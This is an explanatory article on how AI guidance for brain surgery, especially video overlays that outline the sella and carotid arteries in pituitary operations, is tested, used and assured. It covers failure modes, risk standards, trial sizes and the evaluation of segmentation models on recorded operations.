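# AI guidance in brain surgery: how it is tested, used, monitored and regulated

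## What AI guidance does during brain surgery

AI guidance in brain surgery is software that shows a surgeon, during an operation, where something is, what it is or where to go next. Some of it outlines arteries and nerves on live video, some works on scans, and some sorts tissue into tumour and healthy tissue. In nearly all cases, the surgeon still holds the instruments. Live video guidance was first used on neurosurgical patients in operations on the pituitary, a pea-sized hormone gland beneath the brain, and these operations are the clearest example of what the software is for.

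### Removing a pituitary tumour

Surgeons reach most pituitary tumours through the nose. In *Pituitary society expert Delphi consensus*, Marcus, Khan and colleagues (2021) asked eighteen experts from seven countries to agree on a breakdown of the operation, which came to four phases and 40 steps. The surgeon first passes an endoscope, a thin camera, into the nostril and eases aside the turbinates, the curled shelves of bone in the nasal cavity. Behind them is the opening of the sphenoid sinus, an air-filled chamber in the base of the skull. The surgeon widens the opening with punches or a drill, then removes the lining and any thin walls of bone inside. The screen then shows the back wall of the sinus. The bulge in it is the front wall of the sella, the bony hollow that holds the pituitary gland.

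The surgeon next decides where to open the bone, which is the decision video guidance is meant to help with. The surgeon identifies the landmarks around the bulge, opens its front wall, and checks how far the opening reaches, sometimes with a Doppler probe that picks up blood flow in a hidden artery. Then the surgeon cuts the dura, the tough membrane underneath, to reach the tumour. The surgeon removes a large tumour in pieces with ring-shaped scrapers and suction, usually taking the lowest part first, then the sides, then the top. Finally, the surgeon seals the hole so that the fluid around the brain cannot leak out through the nose.

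The two carotid arteries, the main arteries to the brain, run past the sella on either side through the cavernous sinus, a pocket of veins. The optic nerves cross the space just above the sella (Hudson, Khan and colleagues, 2026, *Artificial intelligence in pituitary surgery*). A surgeon who opens the bone too far to one side can tear a carotid, which can cause a stroke or kill the patient. Damage to an optic nerve can blind the patient. Marcus and colleagues list both injuries as possible when the surgeon opens the bone and when the surgeon cuts the dura. During tumour removal, pulling too hard on the outer part of the tumour can also tear a vessel away.

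Surgeons operating through the nose have very little room between the two carotid arteries. *Endoscopic Endonasal Skull Base Surgery Complication Avoidance*, a 2022 review, gives the average distance between them at one level near the sella as 0.96 cm in infants and 1.37 cm at age seventeen, so at seventeen each artery is about 7 mm from the midline. Carotid injury is still rare. The same review reports it in 0.016% to 1% of operations through the nose, with up to 10% of injured patients dying. *Internal Carotid Artery Injury in Transsphenoidal Surgery* (2021) reports eight injuries in more than 6,230 operations at one centre. These rates may well be too low. *Internal Carotid Injury during Skull Base Surgery* (2022) describes the complication as probably underreported and gives a rate of 4–9% for extended operations that go beyond the sella. In an anonymous survey of people attending skull-base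 courses, at least a fifth of the surgeons said they had injured a carotid during their careers.

Surgeons find their way by the ridges and dents that arteries and nerves leave in the bone. These differ from person to person, and Khan, Valetopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence assisted operative anatomy recognition in endoscopic pituitary surgery*, point out that large tumours, earlier surgery and radiotherapy can distort them further. Most endoscopes also give a picture with no depth. Zaletel, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Critical views for safe surgical phase progression*, asked 15 surgeons at 13 centres which landmarks must be in view before moving from one phase to the next. For a large tumour, the essential landmarks before entering the sella are the bulge of the sella, the ridges over both carotids, and the bony landmarks just below and just above the bulge.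 The surgeons judged the ridges over the optic nerves desirable but not essential. The study group wanted criteria that both people and software could check, so the list also specifies what a video system should recognise.

### Navigation, and why it goes stale

Surgeons used computer navigation long before the current AI systems. It shows the position of an instrument on a scan taken earlier. *Surgical advances in the management of brain metastases*, a 2021 review, dates the frameless version to 1986 and describes four steps. The team takes a scan, usually MRI, and loads it into the navigation system. They then match the scan to the patient's head, either by touching landmarks or markers that also appear on the scan or by tracing the surface of the skin. Infrared cameras or electromagnetic sensors then track a probe in the surgeon's hand, and its position appears as a point on the scan.

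The review reports that the matching step is accurate to between 1.6 and 6.2 mm. An error at the upper end would take up nearly all of the 7 mm between midline and artery described above. Drapes, skin retractors, the opening of the skull and the passage of time reduce accuracy further before the surgeon cuts the dura, according to earlier studies collected in *Augmented Reality to Compensate for Navigation Inaccuracies* (2022).

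After the surgeon opens the dura, the brain moves. As fluid drains and tissue is removed, the remaining brain sags or swells, but the scan on the monitor stays the same. Surgeons call this movement brain shift. *Supramaximal Resection in Glioblastoma*, a 2026 review, describes it as continuing throughout the operation and cites an average movement of 4.6 mm at the brain's surface and 5.1 mm at the deep edge of the tumour. In one series the surface moved by as much as 24 mm.

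Those figures come from open operations on tumours within the brain. They probably overstate the problem for the first half of a pituitary operation, where the landmarks are bone, which doesn't shift. The scan still goes out of date, because it shows the front wall of the sella even after the surgeon has drilled it away, and because the membrane above the tumour drops into the space as the surgeon removes the tumour.

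New images taken during surgery can correct the map. *Brainshift correction using navigated intraoperative ultrasound informs intraoperative decision-making during glioma surgery* (Rai, Singh and colleagues, 2025) shows how aligning a new ultrasound image with the old MRI did this in one patient with a tumour near the part of the brain that controls movement. Taking new images usually interrupts the operation. Hudson and colleagues complain that both MRI and ultrasound require the team to pause and position the equipment during pituitary surgery.

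Live video shows the anatomy as it is now and doesn't need to be matched to a scan, but the camera captures only visible surfaces. When software outlines a carotid artery on the back wall of the sphenoid sinus, it infers the artery's position from the shape of the bone in front of it. Navigation can show what lies behind the bone, but may show it in the wrong place.

### The kinds of guidance, and how far each has come

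The newest kind of AI guidance to reach patients outlines structures on live video. In October 2026, a group at University College London and its hospital published the London patient study, *First-in-human evaluation of real-time pixel-level AI-assisted anatomical segmentation in neurosurgery* (Khan, Mao and colleagues, 2026). It covers eight patients, and the software ran in six of them. The first of those operations took place in May, and UCL's hospital trust called it the world's first successful AI-assisted operation of its kind, according to The Next Web's *London surgeons remove brain tumour in first AI-assisted operation of its kind* (2026). The words "of its kind" are needed because a different group had already used video AI in pituitary surgery to draw boxes around structures, as Khan and colleagues note. They claim to be the first to report outlines that follow a structure pixel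 by pixel, together with clinical results.

Other video systems are still prototypes or have been tested only on recorded operations. *F2PASeg* (2025) presents a model for outlining pituitary anatomy, built on 7,845 images from 120 operations. Olei, Sarwin and colleagues (2025), in *The AENEAS Project*, trained a landmark detector for open brain surgery on 78 recordings. Mao, Creighton and colleagues (2026), in *Speak, Segment, Track, Navigate*, describe an experimental system that surgeons can direct by voice during skull base surgery. Other programs recognise which step the operation has reached, and prototype chatbots answer questions about the picture on the screen. Step recognition could lead to advice about when to begin the next step. Danyal Khan, the resident who led the London work, is quoted in The National's *UCL surgeons pioneer AI-aided brain tumour operation* (2026) as saying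 that a surgeon wondering whether to move on might be reassured by what experts in the training videos did at that stage.

Scan-based guidance is already on the market. Albany Medical Center in New York State says it was the first hospital in the world to use Medtronic's Stealth AXiS for complex brain surgery, starting with a pituitary tumour. The system uses AI to map the nerve pathways behind essential brain functions, both for planning and for guidance during the operation. This account comes from the hospital's own announcement, *First to Use AI-Powered Surgical System to Refine Complex Brain Surgery*, which is evidence that the system has been used but of little more. Related software proposes a route for a needle or electrode, which the surgeon has time to study before making any incision, whereas an overlay on moving video has to be judged during the operation.

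Outlines and maps do not identify the tissue at the tip of the instrument. *Challenges and opportunities for new intraoperative optical techniques in the surgical treatment of pituitary adenomas*, a 2025 review, notes that navigation cannot tell one tissue from another, so the surgeon has to judge by eye. Researchers have tried optical methods in operating rooms to help tell tissues apart. AI turns the light signal or microscope image into a label such as "tumour" or "normal gland". For pituitary tumours, this still looks experimental.

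Alerts about device movement are used in a different kind of operation, in which a doctor treats a weak, bulging spot in a brain artery by threading fine tubes through the blood vessels and packing the bulge with metal coils. The doctor has to watch several devices and several screens. *First-in-human, real-time artificial intelligence assisted cerebral aneurysm coiling* describes a preliminary trial of software that alerts the doctor when a device moves. The software has been used in patients only in early studies.

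AI coaching mostly happens after the operation. Software can track the instruments in a recording and measure how efficiently they move and how long they stay in view, and these measures distinguish experts from novices. Hudson and colleagues report that surgeons who reviewed software-indexed recordings of their own operations, alongside a coaching programme, performed measurably better in real surgery six months later. Feedback during the operation is less developed. *Machine Learning for Human-Autonomy Teaming in Surgical Skill Assessment*, a review from October 2026, reports that one system for annotating live surgery had trouble with variations in technique that were missing from its training data.

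The surgeon alone moves the instrument unless a robot arm is used. One type of arm holds a guide in line with a planned path, and another resists or stops the instrument at a boundary. Neurosurgeons have used the first type for years to take biopsies and place electrodes. These arms generally follow a plan that a person has approved, and they may contain no AI.

By October 2026, hospitals could buy AI guidance that works on scans, but AI that draws outlines on live video of brain surgery existed only in research. Hudson and colleagues wrote in August that little was known about the safety or reliability of video systems in pituitary surgery, or about their effect on real operations. Results from six patients add little to that evidence.

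### One cycle of the London system

The cycle starts at the endoscope, which delivers 24 frames a second at ordinary high-definition resolution. A cable carries a copy of the picture to a computer in the operating theatre. Khan and colleagues took the copy from the main monitor rather than the video processor, so that a fault in the AI could not disrupt the picture the surgeon uses. A capture card writes each frame directly into the graphics processor's memory. The system does not depend on the hospital network or a remote server.

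That processor runs a neural network, a vision transformer derived from a general-purpose image model called DINOv3. It divides the image into patches and compares each patch with the others, so it can use the surrounding anatomy to interpret any one spot. The London group trained the model on 2,157 frames from 110 patients. Two trainee neurosurgeons had marked the sella, the carotids, the optic nerves and the recess below the sella by hand, and a senior surgeon spot-checked their work. Press reports of hundreds of videos do not match this model's training data, but may describe the wider research programme. After each operation in the trial, the group added the new patient's images to the training data and retrained the model.

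The network computes the probability that each pixel belongs to a given structure. The software groups the pixels it classes as sella and draws a line around them. Earlier tests with surgeons favoured a line over a coloured patch because a patch adds to the surgeon's mental load.

The confidence label comes from the same probabilities. If the network has classed *N* pixels as sella, with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the label is their average:

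confidence = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*ₙ) / *N*

The software recalculates this for each frame, about every 42 milliseconds, and smooths it so that the number does not flicker. It does the same separately for the carotids. The surgeon sees something like "Sella: 92%". Khan and colleagues say that this percentage is not a direct measure of accuracy. The formula averages only pixels already classed as sella, so any part of the sella that the network missed has no effect on the number, and a patch of carotid classed as sella with high confidence raises it.

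The display is off by default. One foot pedal brings up the outline and a second brings up the confidence label, both on a secondary monitor, while the main screen stays unchanged. In tests before surgery, the software took 50 to 100 milliseconds from camera to overlay, or between one and two and a half frames. The team used the system only just before opening the bone and the dura, when surgeons would normally use navigation or the Doppler probe. They did not use it during the tumour removal that follows, when the carotid is still at risk.

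### Wrong, late, absent or misread

AI guidance can be wrong. In the first London operation, the software's outline of the sella, which marks where it is safe to enter, partly covered a carotid artery. Instruments passing in front of the camera also distorted the overlay. Some of these errors are much more dangerous than others. An outline of the sella that is too small may lead to a cramped opening and a longer operation, while one that extends too far sideways could guide the surgeon towards the artery.

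An overlay can be correct for the video frame it was computed from but appear in the wrong place if the camera has moved since. In one London case, surgeons noticed a lag between the two monitors. The group attributed it to running the computer continuously for a long time across two operations, and it was gone at the next session. But the measured delay in that case was about 100 milliseconds, no worse than the top of the range in advance testing. Either surgeons can notice a delay that short, or the software's timing leaves out part of the delay before the image reaches the surgeon's eye. Navigation after brain shift is an extreme case of the same problem, because the image it uses is hours or days old.

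Losing the software's guidance is harmless when the whole team knows it is unavailable. In two London cases on the same day, the computer failed to restart properly and the operations went ahead without it. It is harder to notice when the software leaves out only some structures. In a later patient with distorted anatomy, it outlined the sella but not the carotid arteries. The screen looks the same whether there is no artery nearby or the software has failed to detect one, so a surgeon used to seeing both structures outlined could take the missing outline as a sign that no artery is near.

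Finally, the surgeon can misread a correct output. They may take "Sella: 92%" to mean that there is a 92% chance the line is right, or even that it is safe to cut. The outline also appears on a second screen, so the surgeon has to transfer it by eye to the one in use. Even skilled surgeons can misread accurate images. When Zaletel and colleagues showed six surgeons short clips from real operations and asked whether it was safe to proceed, some judgements on deliberately incomplete views differed from the reference answer. The group attributed this to surgeons misjudging the context of a brief clip. The London team received a briefing on the system's limits beforehand, and the study does not record a case of misreading, but it was poorly suited to finding one.

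### What "in control" leaves open

Public accounts of the London operations offer the same reassurance. The Pituitary Foundation, a British patient charity, said the surgeon "remains in control throughout" in a September 2026 article written with Hani Marcus, the neurosurgeon who led the operations. This is accurate, because the software cannot move an instrument and shows its outline only after someone presses the pedal. Khan and colleagues gave the system a more limited role, introducing it as a training and educational tool and leaving direct support for decisions to later versions.

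Guidance is only useful if it changes what the surgeon does, which is also how a bad outline can do harm. In their 2024 experiment, which involved no patients, Khan and colleagues asked 24 people, from medical students to specialists in pituitary surgery, to draw the sella on six still images each. They then laid the software's outline over each drawing and let the participant keep or alter the drawing. Participants altered 76 of the 144 drawings, just over half. The drawings improved on average, but in every group some got worse, on between 17% and 22% of the images. Specialists changed their drawings less often than students did, but still changed more than a third.

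Giving the surgeon control of the pedal does not solve this problem. Surgeons have most reason to press the pedal when the landmarks are hard to read, as they are after a previous operation or when the tumour has spread sideways. Khan and colleagues say the model most needs more training data for these same cases, so surgeons may well be asking for help where the software is weakest.

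## Deciding what must be shown before use

The makers of a guidance system must say what it is for before anyone can test whether it is safe. Khan and colleagues, in their still-image study, suggested that an outline of the sella could be used to teach trainees, to help a surgeon decide where to open the bone, or to warn of nearby arteries and nerves. One neural network could serve all of these uses, but the dangerous mistake would be different for each.

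On a teaching display, a wrong outline gives a trainee a wrong idea of the anatomy, which the supervising surgeon can correct. When a surgeon uses the outline as a second opinion, the dangerous mistake is a sella drawn wide enough to cover a carotid artery. For a warning system, the danger is a missed artery, because the surgeon will take the lack of a warning to mean that no artery is there. Developers can make the second opinion safer by drawing the sella slightly too small, although this risks a cramped opening. Drawing the artery slightly too large makes the warning system safer but risks false alarms.

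The stated use also has to match how surgeons use the system in the operating theatre. The London group called its system a training tool, yet surgeons brought up the outline just before opening the bone. Evidence that the system works for training isn't enough to support using it at that point in an operation. *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* (2023) tells manufacturers to write down the intended use and its limits at the start, so that nobody later extends the system's role in an unsafe way.

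### From hazards to claims

Manufacturers of medical devices manage risk under an international standard, ISO 14971, which covers a device's whole life from design to everyday use. It separates a hazardous situation from the harm that may follow. *Risk-based evaluation of machine learning-based classification methods used for medical devices* applies this distinction to software errors. A wrong output exposes the patient to danger but does not injure anyone by itself, so the chance of harm is the product of two probabilities:

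chance of harm = *p*₁ × *p*₂

Here *p*₁ is the chance of the error and *p*₂ is the chance that the error leads to injury. Suppose, for illustration, that the outline covers part of a carotid in 1 operation in 20, and that the surgeon follows it into the artery in 1 in 50 of those. The software would then cause one injury per 1,000 operations. Engineers can lower *p*₁ by improving the network, but *p*₂ depends on the surgeon, the display and the other checks the team makes.

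The healthcare guidance recommends finding hazards by asking, for each piece of information in the system, what would happen if it were incorrect, early, late or missing. It also recommends involving clinicians, because engineers working alone are unlikely to think of everything. For live video guidance, this exercise might produce a list like the following.

| Hazard | Claim to test | Finding that would defeat the claim |
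|---|---|---|
| The sella outline covers a carotid | The outline stays off the artery in all but a stated share of operations | More overlaps than that, or overlaps concentrated in patients with earlier surgery |
| The outline lags behind the camera | The delay never shifts the line by more than a stated distance | The line strays further when the camera moves quickly |
| The software misses an artery | Surgeons can tell a missed artery from an absent one | Surgeons in a simulation take a blank area as clear |
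| The surgeon misreads the confidence label | Surgeons know what the percentage measures | Surgeons treat it as the chance that it is safe to cut |
| The software stops working | The team can carry on without it at any point | The team has skipped a check because it expected the overlay |

ISO 14971 also ranks the ways to reduce a risk. According to *First experiences with the implementation of the European standard EN 62304*, which describes applying a related software standard to a radiotherapy unit, manufacturers should first try to remove the danger through design, then add protective measures, and only then rely on information for users. To reduce the risk to the carotid arteries through design, a developer could make the software hide the sella outline whenever it cannot find both arteries. A prompt to use the Doppler probe would be a protective measure. The briefing that the London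 surgeons received on the system's limits counts as information for users, the last and weakest option.

The manufacturer must also check that a remedy creates no new danger. Hiding the outline when an artery is missing would leave surgeons without it for many of the patients whose anatomy is hardest to read. That may still be the right choice, but the manufacturer must justify it.

The standard does not define an acceptable level of risk, as *Embedded Sensor Systems in Medical Devices* points out, so two manufacturers could follow it faithfully and set different limits.

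### Turning a hazard into a number

The University of York's AMLAS method helps developers turn a hazard into a numerical requirement that a neural network can pass or fail, a step that ISO 14971 leaves to the manufacturer. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages. Developers define the machine-learning component's role, set its safety requirements, justify the data, train the model, verify it on fresh data and test it inside the full system. Each stage contributes part of an assurance case, which is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

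Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, use the example of a self-driving car that must recognise stop signs. They start from how many signs a careful and competent human driver might miss in 1,000 miles. They then use the number of signs the car will pass in that distance to set an allowed chance of missing any one sign. The camera sees each sign in many frames, so they convert this chance into a requirement that the software detect the sign in 95% of frames within 80 metres. The software must also place the sign within 1.2 metres of its true position. They translate these limits into a score that machine-learning engineers use, which the software must reach in rain, fog and glare, and when the sign is partly hidden.

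The method covers only the machine-learning component. It takes the safety requirements of the wider system as given, and the written argument must state this assumption. Hawkins and colleagues tell developers to allow for automation bias when they rely on a human to catch errors. But *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* objects that this kind of assurance does not fully address how clinicians and software work together. This matters for an overlay, which can injure a patient only by influencing what the surgeon does.

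### An assurance case for one hazard

In the first hazard in the table, the overlay marks a carotid artery as safe to open. The top claim for this hazard might be that when a surgeon uses this version of the software as a second opinion, just before opening the front wall of the sella in a first operation for a pituitary tumour, the outline does not lead the surgeon to open over a carotid more often than the agreed limit. Each phrase narrows what the evidence has to cover. The claim specifies "this version" because the London group retrained its model after every operation, so the first patient's results came from different software than the last patient's.

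Four smaller claims could support it.

1. **The outline stays off the artery.** The evidence would come from recordings of patients, and preferably hospitals, that the network had never seen. Scans should help to fix the artery's true position, since surgeons looking at the video can only infer it from the bone. The developer should count operations with any overlap while the outline was on display, because one bad second at the wrong moment is enough. A limit in millimetres also needs converting into pixels, and the conversion changes with the distance between the endoscope and the bone.
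2. **It does so in difficult patients.** Blood, a smeared lens, instruments, earlier surgery and sideways tumour growth take the place of rain and fog. The developer should report each separately. The healthcare guidance warns that a high overall score says little about rare conditions if the data contain few examples of them.
3. **Surgeons notice when the outline is wrong.** Testers could misplace the outline on purpose during simulated operations and count how many surgeons follow it. The London system's confidence label cannot support this claim, because it can be high when the outline is wrong.
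4. **Another check catches what the surgeon misses.** The Doppler probe can do this, but only if surgeons go on using it when an overlay is available. Records of real operations would show whether they do.

Multiplying the failure rates of these safeguards together would probably give too optimistic a result, because the same patients are likely to be difficult for both the software and the surgeon. If the outline is wrong in 5% of operations and surgeons overlook one wrong outline in ten, multiplying suggests that 0.5% of operations go ahead with an unnoticed error. But if all the wrong outlines fall in distorted anatomy, and surgeons there overlook half of them, the figure is 2.5%.

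In the first London operation, the outline partly covered a carotid artery, which is evidence against the first claim. Retraining may have fixed the fault, but the new version needs its own evidence.

### Why counting injuries takes too long

The most direct evidence would be the number of patients whose carotid the surgeon injured. *Internal Carotid Artery Injury in Transsphenoidal Surgery*, from a large Moscow centre, reports eight such injuries, or 0.12% of its operations, and two of the eight patients died. *Management of Major Arterial Injuries* (2025) found 15 injuries to major arteries, a slightly wider category, in 5,640 endoscopic operations at another centre (0.27%). *Endoscopic Endonasal Skull Base Surgery Complication Avoidance* gives 0.3% for approaches through the sella. Underreporting may mean the true rates are higher.

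At such rates, a run of operations without an injury proves little. If each operation carries a chance *p* of injury, the chance of *n* operations in a row without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean run that long would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and so

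*p* ≈ 3 / *n*

Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Complication avoidance protocols in endoscopic pituitary adenoma surgery* reports no carotid injuries in 514 patients. That is a good record, but the upper bound on the injury rate is 3/514, or about 0.6%, nearly five times the Moscow rate. To rule out a rate above 0.5%, a team needs about 600 cases without an injury. The London hospital does 150 to 200 pituitary operations a year, so it would need three to four years. The approximation is too rough for six patients, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 39%.

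Even 600 cases may not be enough. A system that matched the Moscow rate would have about an even chance of at least one injury in 600 operations, and a single injury raises the number needed to about 950. The rule also holds only if the software stays the same throughout and the team misses no injuries. In one Moscow patient, the first X-ray study of the arteries after the injury looked normal, and doctors saw the damage only when they repeated the study on the eighth day.

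Showing that guidance prevents injuries is harder still, because it takes a comparison. Suppose that surgeons injure a carotid in 1% of operations without the software, near the top of the published range, and in 0.5% with it. Investigators usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the trial's power) and no more than a 5% chance of declaring a difference in either direction when none exists. Those choices fix the two constants in the usual formula for the number of patients in each arm:

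*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

In this formula, *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the injury rates in the two arms, 0.01 and 0.005. The bracketed term is 0.0149 and the denominator is 0.000025, so each arm needs about 4,700 patients. One hospital the size of London's would need 47 to 63 years to treat both arms. Fifty such hospitals could do it in about a year if every patient took part.

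A starting rate of 1% is also high, and a lower rate would require a larger trial. To detect a halving of any small rate, each arm needs roughly 47 patients divided by the starting rate, which comes to nearly 16,000 at 0.3% and about 39,000 at 0.12%. Halving the rate may also be unrealistic. In Moscow, five of the eight injuries happened while the surgeon was reaching the sella or opening the dura, and three during work inside the cavernous sinus. If that pattern holds elsewhere, an overlay used only in the first of those stages, as in London, would have to prevent four out of five injuries in that stage to halve the total.

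### What a surrogate has to do

Developers therefore use surrogate measures that can be recorded more often than injuries, such as the accuracy of the outline, its distance from the artery, wrong decisions in simulations and scores for surgical skill.

Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, used this approach to test software that recommends fluids and blood-pressure drugs for sepsis, a severe infection that damages organs. Following AMLAS, they defined four dangerous decisions, such as leaving very low blood pressure almost untreated, and looked for them in old intensive-care records, so they could test the software without harming patients. Doctors had made one of these decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 points in the records. The software would have done so at 20,079 points, and at 18,929 after the group retrained it with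 a penalty for dangerous choices.

The weakness is the definition of a dangerous decision. When blood pressure was very low, doctors left it almost untreated more than half the time. Festor and colleagues suggest some may have accepted the low pressure because the patient was otherwise fairly well. If so, the count of dangerous decisions includes some reasonable ones, and a lower count does not necessarily mean fewer deaths. The group calls its approach necessary but not sufficient.

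The accuracy of an outline can substitute for a direct measure of artery injuries only if better accuracy reliably leads to fewer injuries. The usual overlap scores, such as Dice, are inadequate for this purpose because they count an area wrongly marked over the carotid the same as one of equal size over harmless bone. In the still-image study by Khan and colleagues, the share of marked area that lay wrongly outside the sella fell from 24.6% to 19.8% after participants saw the software's outline. That is encouraging, but the figure does not separate artery from bone, and among specialists it fell only from 24.0% to 23.2%.

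The surrogate must also capture every effect the software has on the risk, which is harder. *Real-time Computer Vision Assisted Navigation for Endoscopic Pituitary Surgery* reports a simulation trial in which surgeons' technical scores and workload both rose with the overlay. A trial that recorded only the scores would have missed the increase in workload. Surgeons might also come to rely on the overlay and use the Doppler probe less, which could make patients less safe even as the overlay's outlines improved. The Moscow group says it saw no further carotid injuries after it made Doppler routine.

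Recordings of operations that ended in a carotid injury would allow a partial check. Developers could run the software on them to see whether its outline strayed over the artery more often than in uneventful operations. Injuries are rare at any one centre, but many centres could pool their recordings. The test would show whether the software fails in the patients who get hurt, but not what their surgeons would have done if they had seen the overlay.

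### Where to set the bar

Hawkins and colleagues suggest three sources for a limit on risk: the performance of an existing system, existing standards, and the judgement of experts and users. In surgery, the existing system is the surgeon working without AI guidance.

No trial can prove that two rates are identical, so a standard of "no worse than the surgeon alone" requires someone to decide how much worse would be tolerable. With a starting rate of 0.3%, ruling out a doubling would take about 5,200 patients in each arm. The result also depends on which surgeons the software is compared with. The Moscow paper cites carotid injury rates of 1.4% among surgeons who have done fewer than 200 of these operations and 0.4% among those who have done more than 500, so software could meet the standard against the less experienced group but not the more experienced one. Guidance that is merely no worse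 also needs some other benefit, such as shorter operations or better teaching, to justify its use.

Anyone who claims that guidance prevents injuries should have to show that it is better than the surgeon alone. At present, showing this by counting injuries would require a very large trial across many hospitals.

A fixed error limit is much easier to test. A hospital might require that the outline touch a carotid in no more than 1 operation in 200. By the rule of three, 600 recorded operations without an overlap would meet that limit, with no risk to patients. Hospitals could collect that many recordings, though it is more than five times the 110 patients whose video trained the London model. However, setting the limit at 1 in 200 depends on a guess about how often surgeons will follow a bad outline.

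The argument for a strict standard begins with the fact that the injury is serious and experienced surgeons rarely cause it. They already have navigation and Doppler, so patients can get careful surgery during testing. A fault in widely used software would also recur in every hospital that installed it, while one surgeon's bad habit affects only that surgeon's patients. Because injuries are so rare, hospitals might use a harmful system for years before anyone noticed.

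If the software works, delaying its use also harms patients. If it moved inexperienced surgeons just a tenth of the way from the 1.4% rate of carotid injury to the 0.4% rate, it would prevent one injury in every 1,000 of their operations. Those injuries would continue during each year of delay, and requiring proof from injury counts could keep a useful system out of hospitals for decades. However, this argument assumes the benefit that the testing is meant to establish.

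The most defensible requirement before surgeons rely on an overlay in patients seems to be a fixed limit on dangerous overlaps, backed by simulations with deliberately wrong outlines. It is strict about the error that could kill a patient, and a developer could meet it in months. The simulations should include inexperienced surgeons. They have the most to gain from the overlay, but in the still-image study the least experienced participants were also the most likely to make a drawing worse after seeing the software's outline.

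## Testing the software on recorded operations

Developers can measure how often an overlay wrongly extends onto an artery by running the software on recordings of past operations. Surgeons outline the structures by hand on frames from those recordings. The outlines they agree on serve as the ground truth, and developers score the software by how closely it reproduces them. The score also depends on which recordings are chosen and how carefully they are labelled.

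### Choosing the recordings

The simplest fair rule for choosing test recordings is to include every operation a hospital performed over some period, but developers often leave out the difficult ones. In *Deep Learning for Automatic Segmentation of Pituitary Adenomas*, Agosti, Guirges and colleagues (2025) trained several networks to outline tumour tissue, mainly so that surgeons could spot remnants near the end of the removal. Of 39 recordings, they dropped six that were too often out of focus, two with obscured views and eleven with long stretches of bleeding. They also excluded patients with earlier treatment in the area. They picked 35 frames by hand from each of the 20 remaining recordings and kept three recordings for the final test. The best network reached a Dice score of 0.89, where 1 means perfect overlap with the experts' outlines.

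So the network can follow the edge of a tumour in a clear picture. The test did not show whether it can do so through blood, which is often in view at the stage the group had in mind. If it had scored a hypothetical 0.5 on the 19 discarded recordings, its average over all 39 would have been about 0.70.

Khan and colleagues also chose clear frames for their still-image experiment, because blood, instruments or bone hid part of the sella in many of the others. But when a surgeon presses the pedal during an operation, the software draws an outline on the current image, even if part of the sella is hidden.

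A better test would keep every recording, so that the developer could report the separate scores for difficult conditions that an assurance case needs. It would also count the frames in which the software draws no outline, because a score based only on drawn outlines would leave them out. Repeat operations and giant tumours are uncommon, so developers will probably have to find recordings of them at several hospitals.

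### Labelling the images

The London model used in the still-image experiment was built from 64 recorded operations. Khan and colleagues took ten frames from each, covering the ten seconds before the surgeon opened the bone, which gave 640 images. Two trainee neurosurgeons outlined the sella on each image and settled their differences by discussion. Two consultants, who had performed the operations and could watch the full recordings, then independently reviewed and adjusted the outlines. The group defined the edge of the sella, which can be faint, as the place where the bulge flattens out or a neighbouring structure, such as a carotid, begins.

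The group measured the labellers' agreement with the Dice score, which compares two outlines, *A* and *B*, by the area they share:

Dice = 2 × |*A* ∩ *B*| / (|*A*| + |*B*|)

Here |*A*| and |*B*| are the numbers of pixels inside each outline, and |*A* ∩ *B*| is the number inside both. On 20 randomly selected images, the trainees' outlines scored 76.4% against each other's and 80.2% against the consultants'. The two consultants' outlines scored 85.2% against each other's.

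These disagreements are large for such a small space. If the sella appears as a circle 12 mm across and two surgeons draw circles of that size in slightly different places, a Dice score of 85.2% means the centres of their circles are about 1.4 mm apart, and a score of 76.4% means they are about 2.2 mm apart. A carotid 7 mm from the midline, as in the average measurements given earlier, would be only 1 mm beyond the edge of the sella.

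A measure of the software's accuracy can't be more precise than the outlines it is scored against. Software that scores 86% on images where consultants agree at 85% has done about as well as a second consultant, and another program that scores 88% may be no better. A score far above the consultants' agreement may mean only that the software reproduces the habits of the people who labelled its training images. The consultants' figure may be a little high, because both consultants seem to have started from the same trainee outlines. The newer London model relies on trainees' outlines that a senior surgeon only spot-checked, so its labels may well be less consistent than the earlier ones.

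Developers could use the surgeons' disagreement in scoring the software instead of settling it. Several surgeons would separately outline the sella on each test image. A pixel that the software marked as sella but every surgeon had placed outside it would be a definite error. Pixels on which the surgeons differed would be counted separately.

### Keeping the test separate

Frames from the same operation look very similar, so developers have to split their data by patient. If the London group had tested its software on a random fifth of its 640 images, then for each test image, about seven of the nine other frames from the same ten seconds would, on average, have been in the training set. The software could then have scored well by recognising the patient. Khan and colleagues trained the newer model on 97 patients and tested it on 13 others.

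The number of patients also limits what a test can prove, however many frames each patient supplies. Even if no outline had touched a carotid in any of the 13 patients, the 95% upper bound on the share of operations with such an error would be 21%. For a test on 20 patients, it would be 14%. Supporting a limit of 1 in 200 would take about 600 operations, far more than either test included.

Developers can also get misleadingly good results by checking the test set repeatedly while they adjust the software. *PitVis-2023 challenge* (Das, Khan and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that guarded against this. The organisers, at University College London and its hospital, released 25 recordings of pituitary surgery, with the surgical step and the instruments labelled for every second, and kept eight others private. Nine teams from six countries submitted 18 entries, which the organisers ran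 themselves. Entries could use only the frames up to the current moment, as in live surgery, and had to process ten minutes of video in less than one minute.

All 33 recordings came from one hospital, but the training and test sets differed. The test operations dated from December 2018 to January 2021, and the training operations from July 2021 to December 2022. Surgeons used cup forceps and an irrigation syringe fairly often in the training operations but very little in the earlier test operations. Das and colleagues attribute this difference to changes in the available instruments and in technique. In practice, surgeons will use the software in operations later than those it was trained on, so testing it on the most recent recordings would be more realistic.

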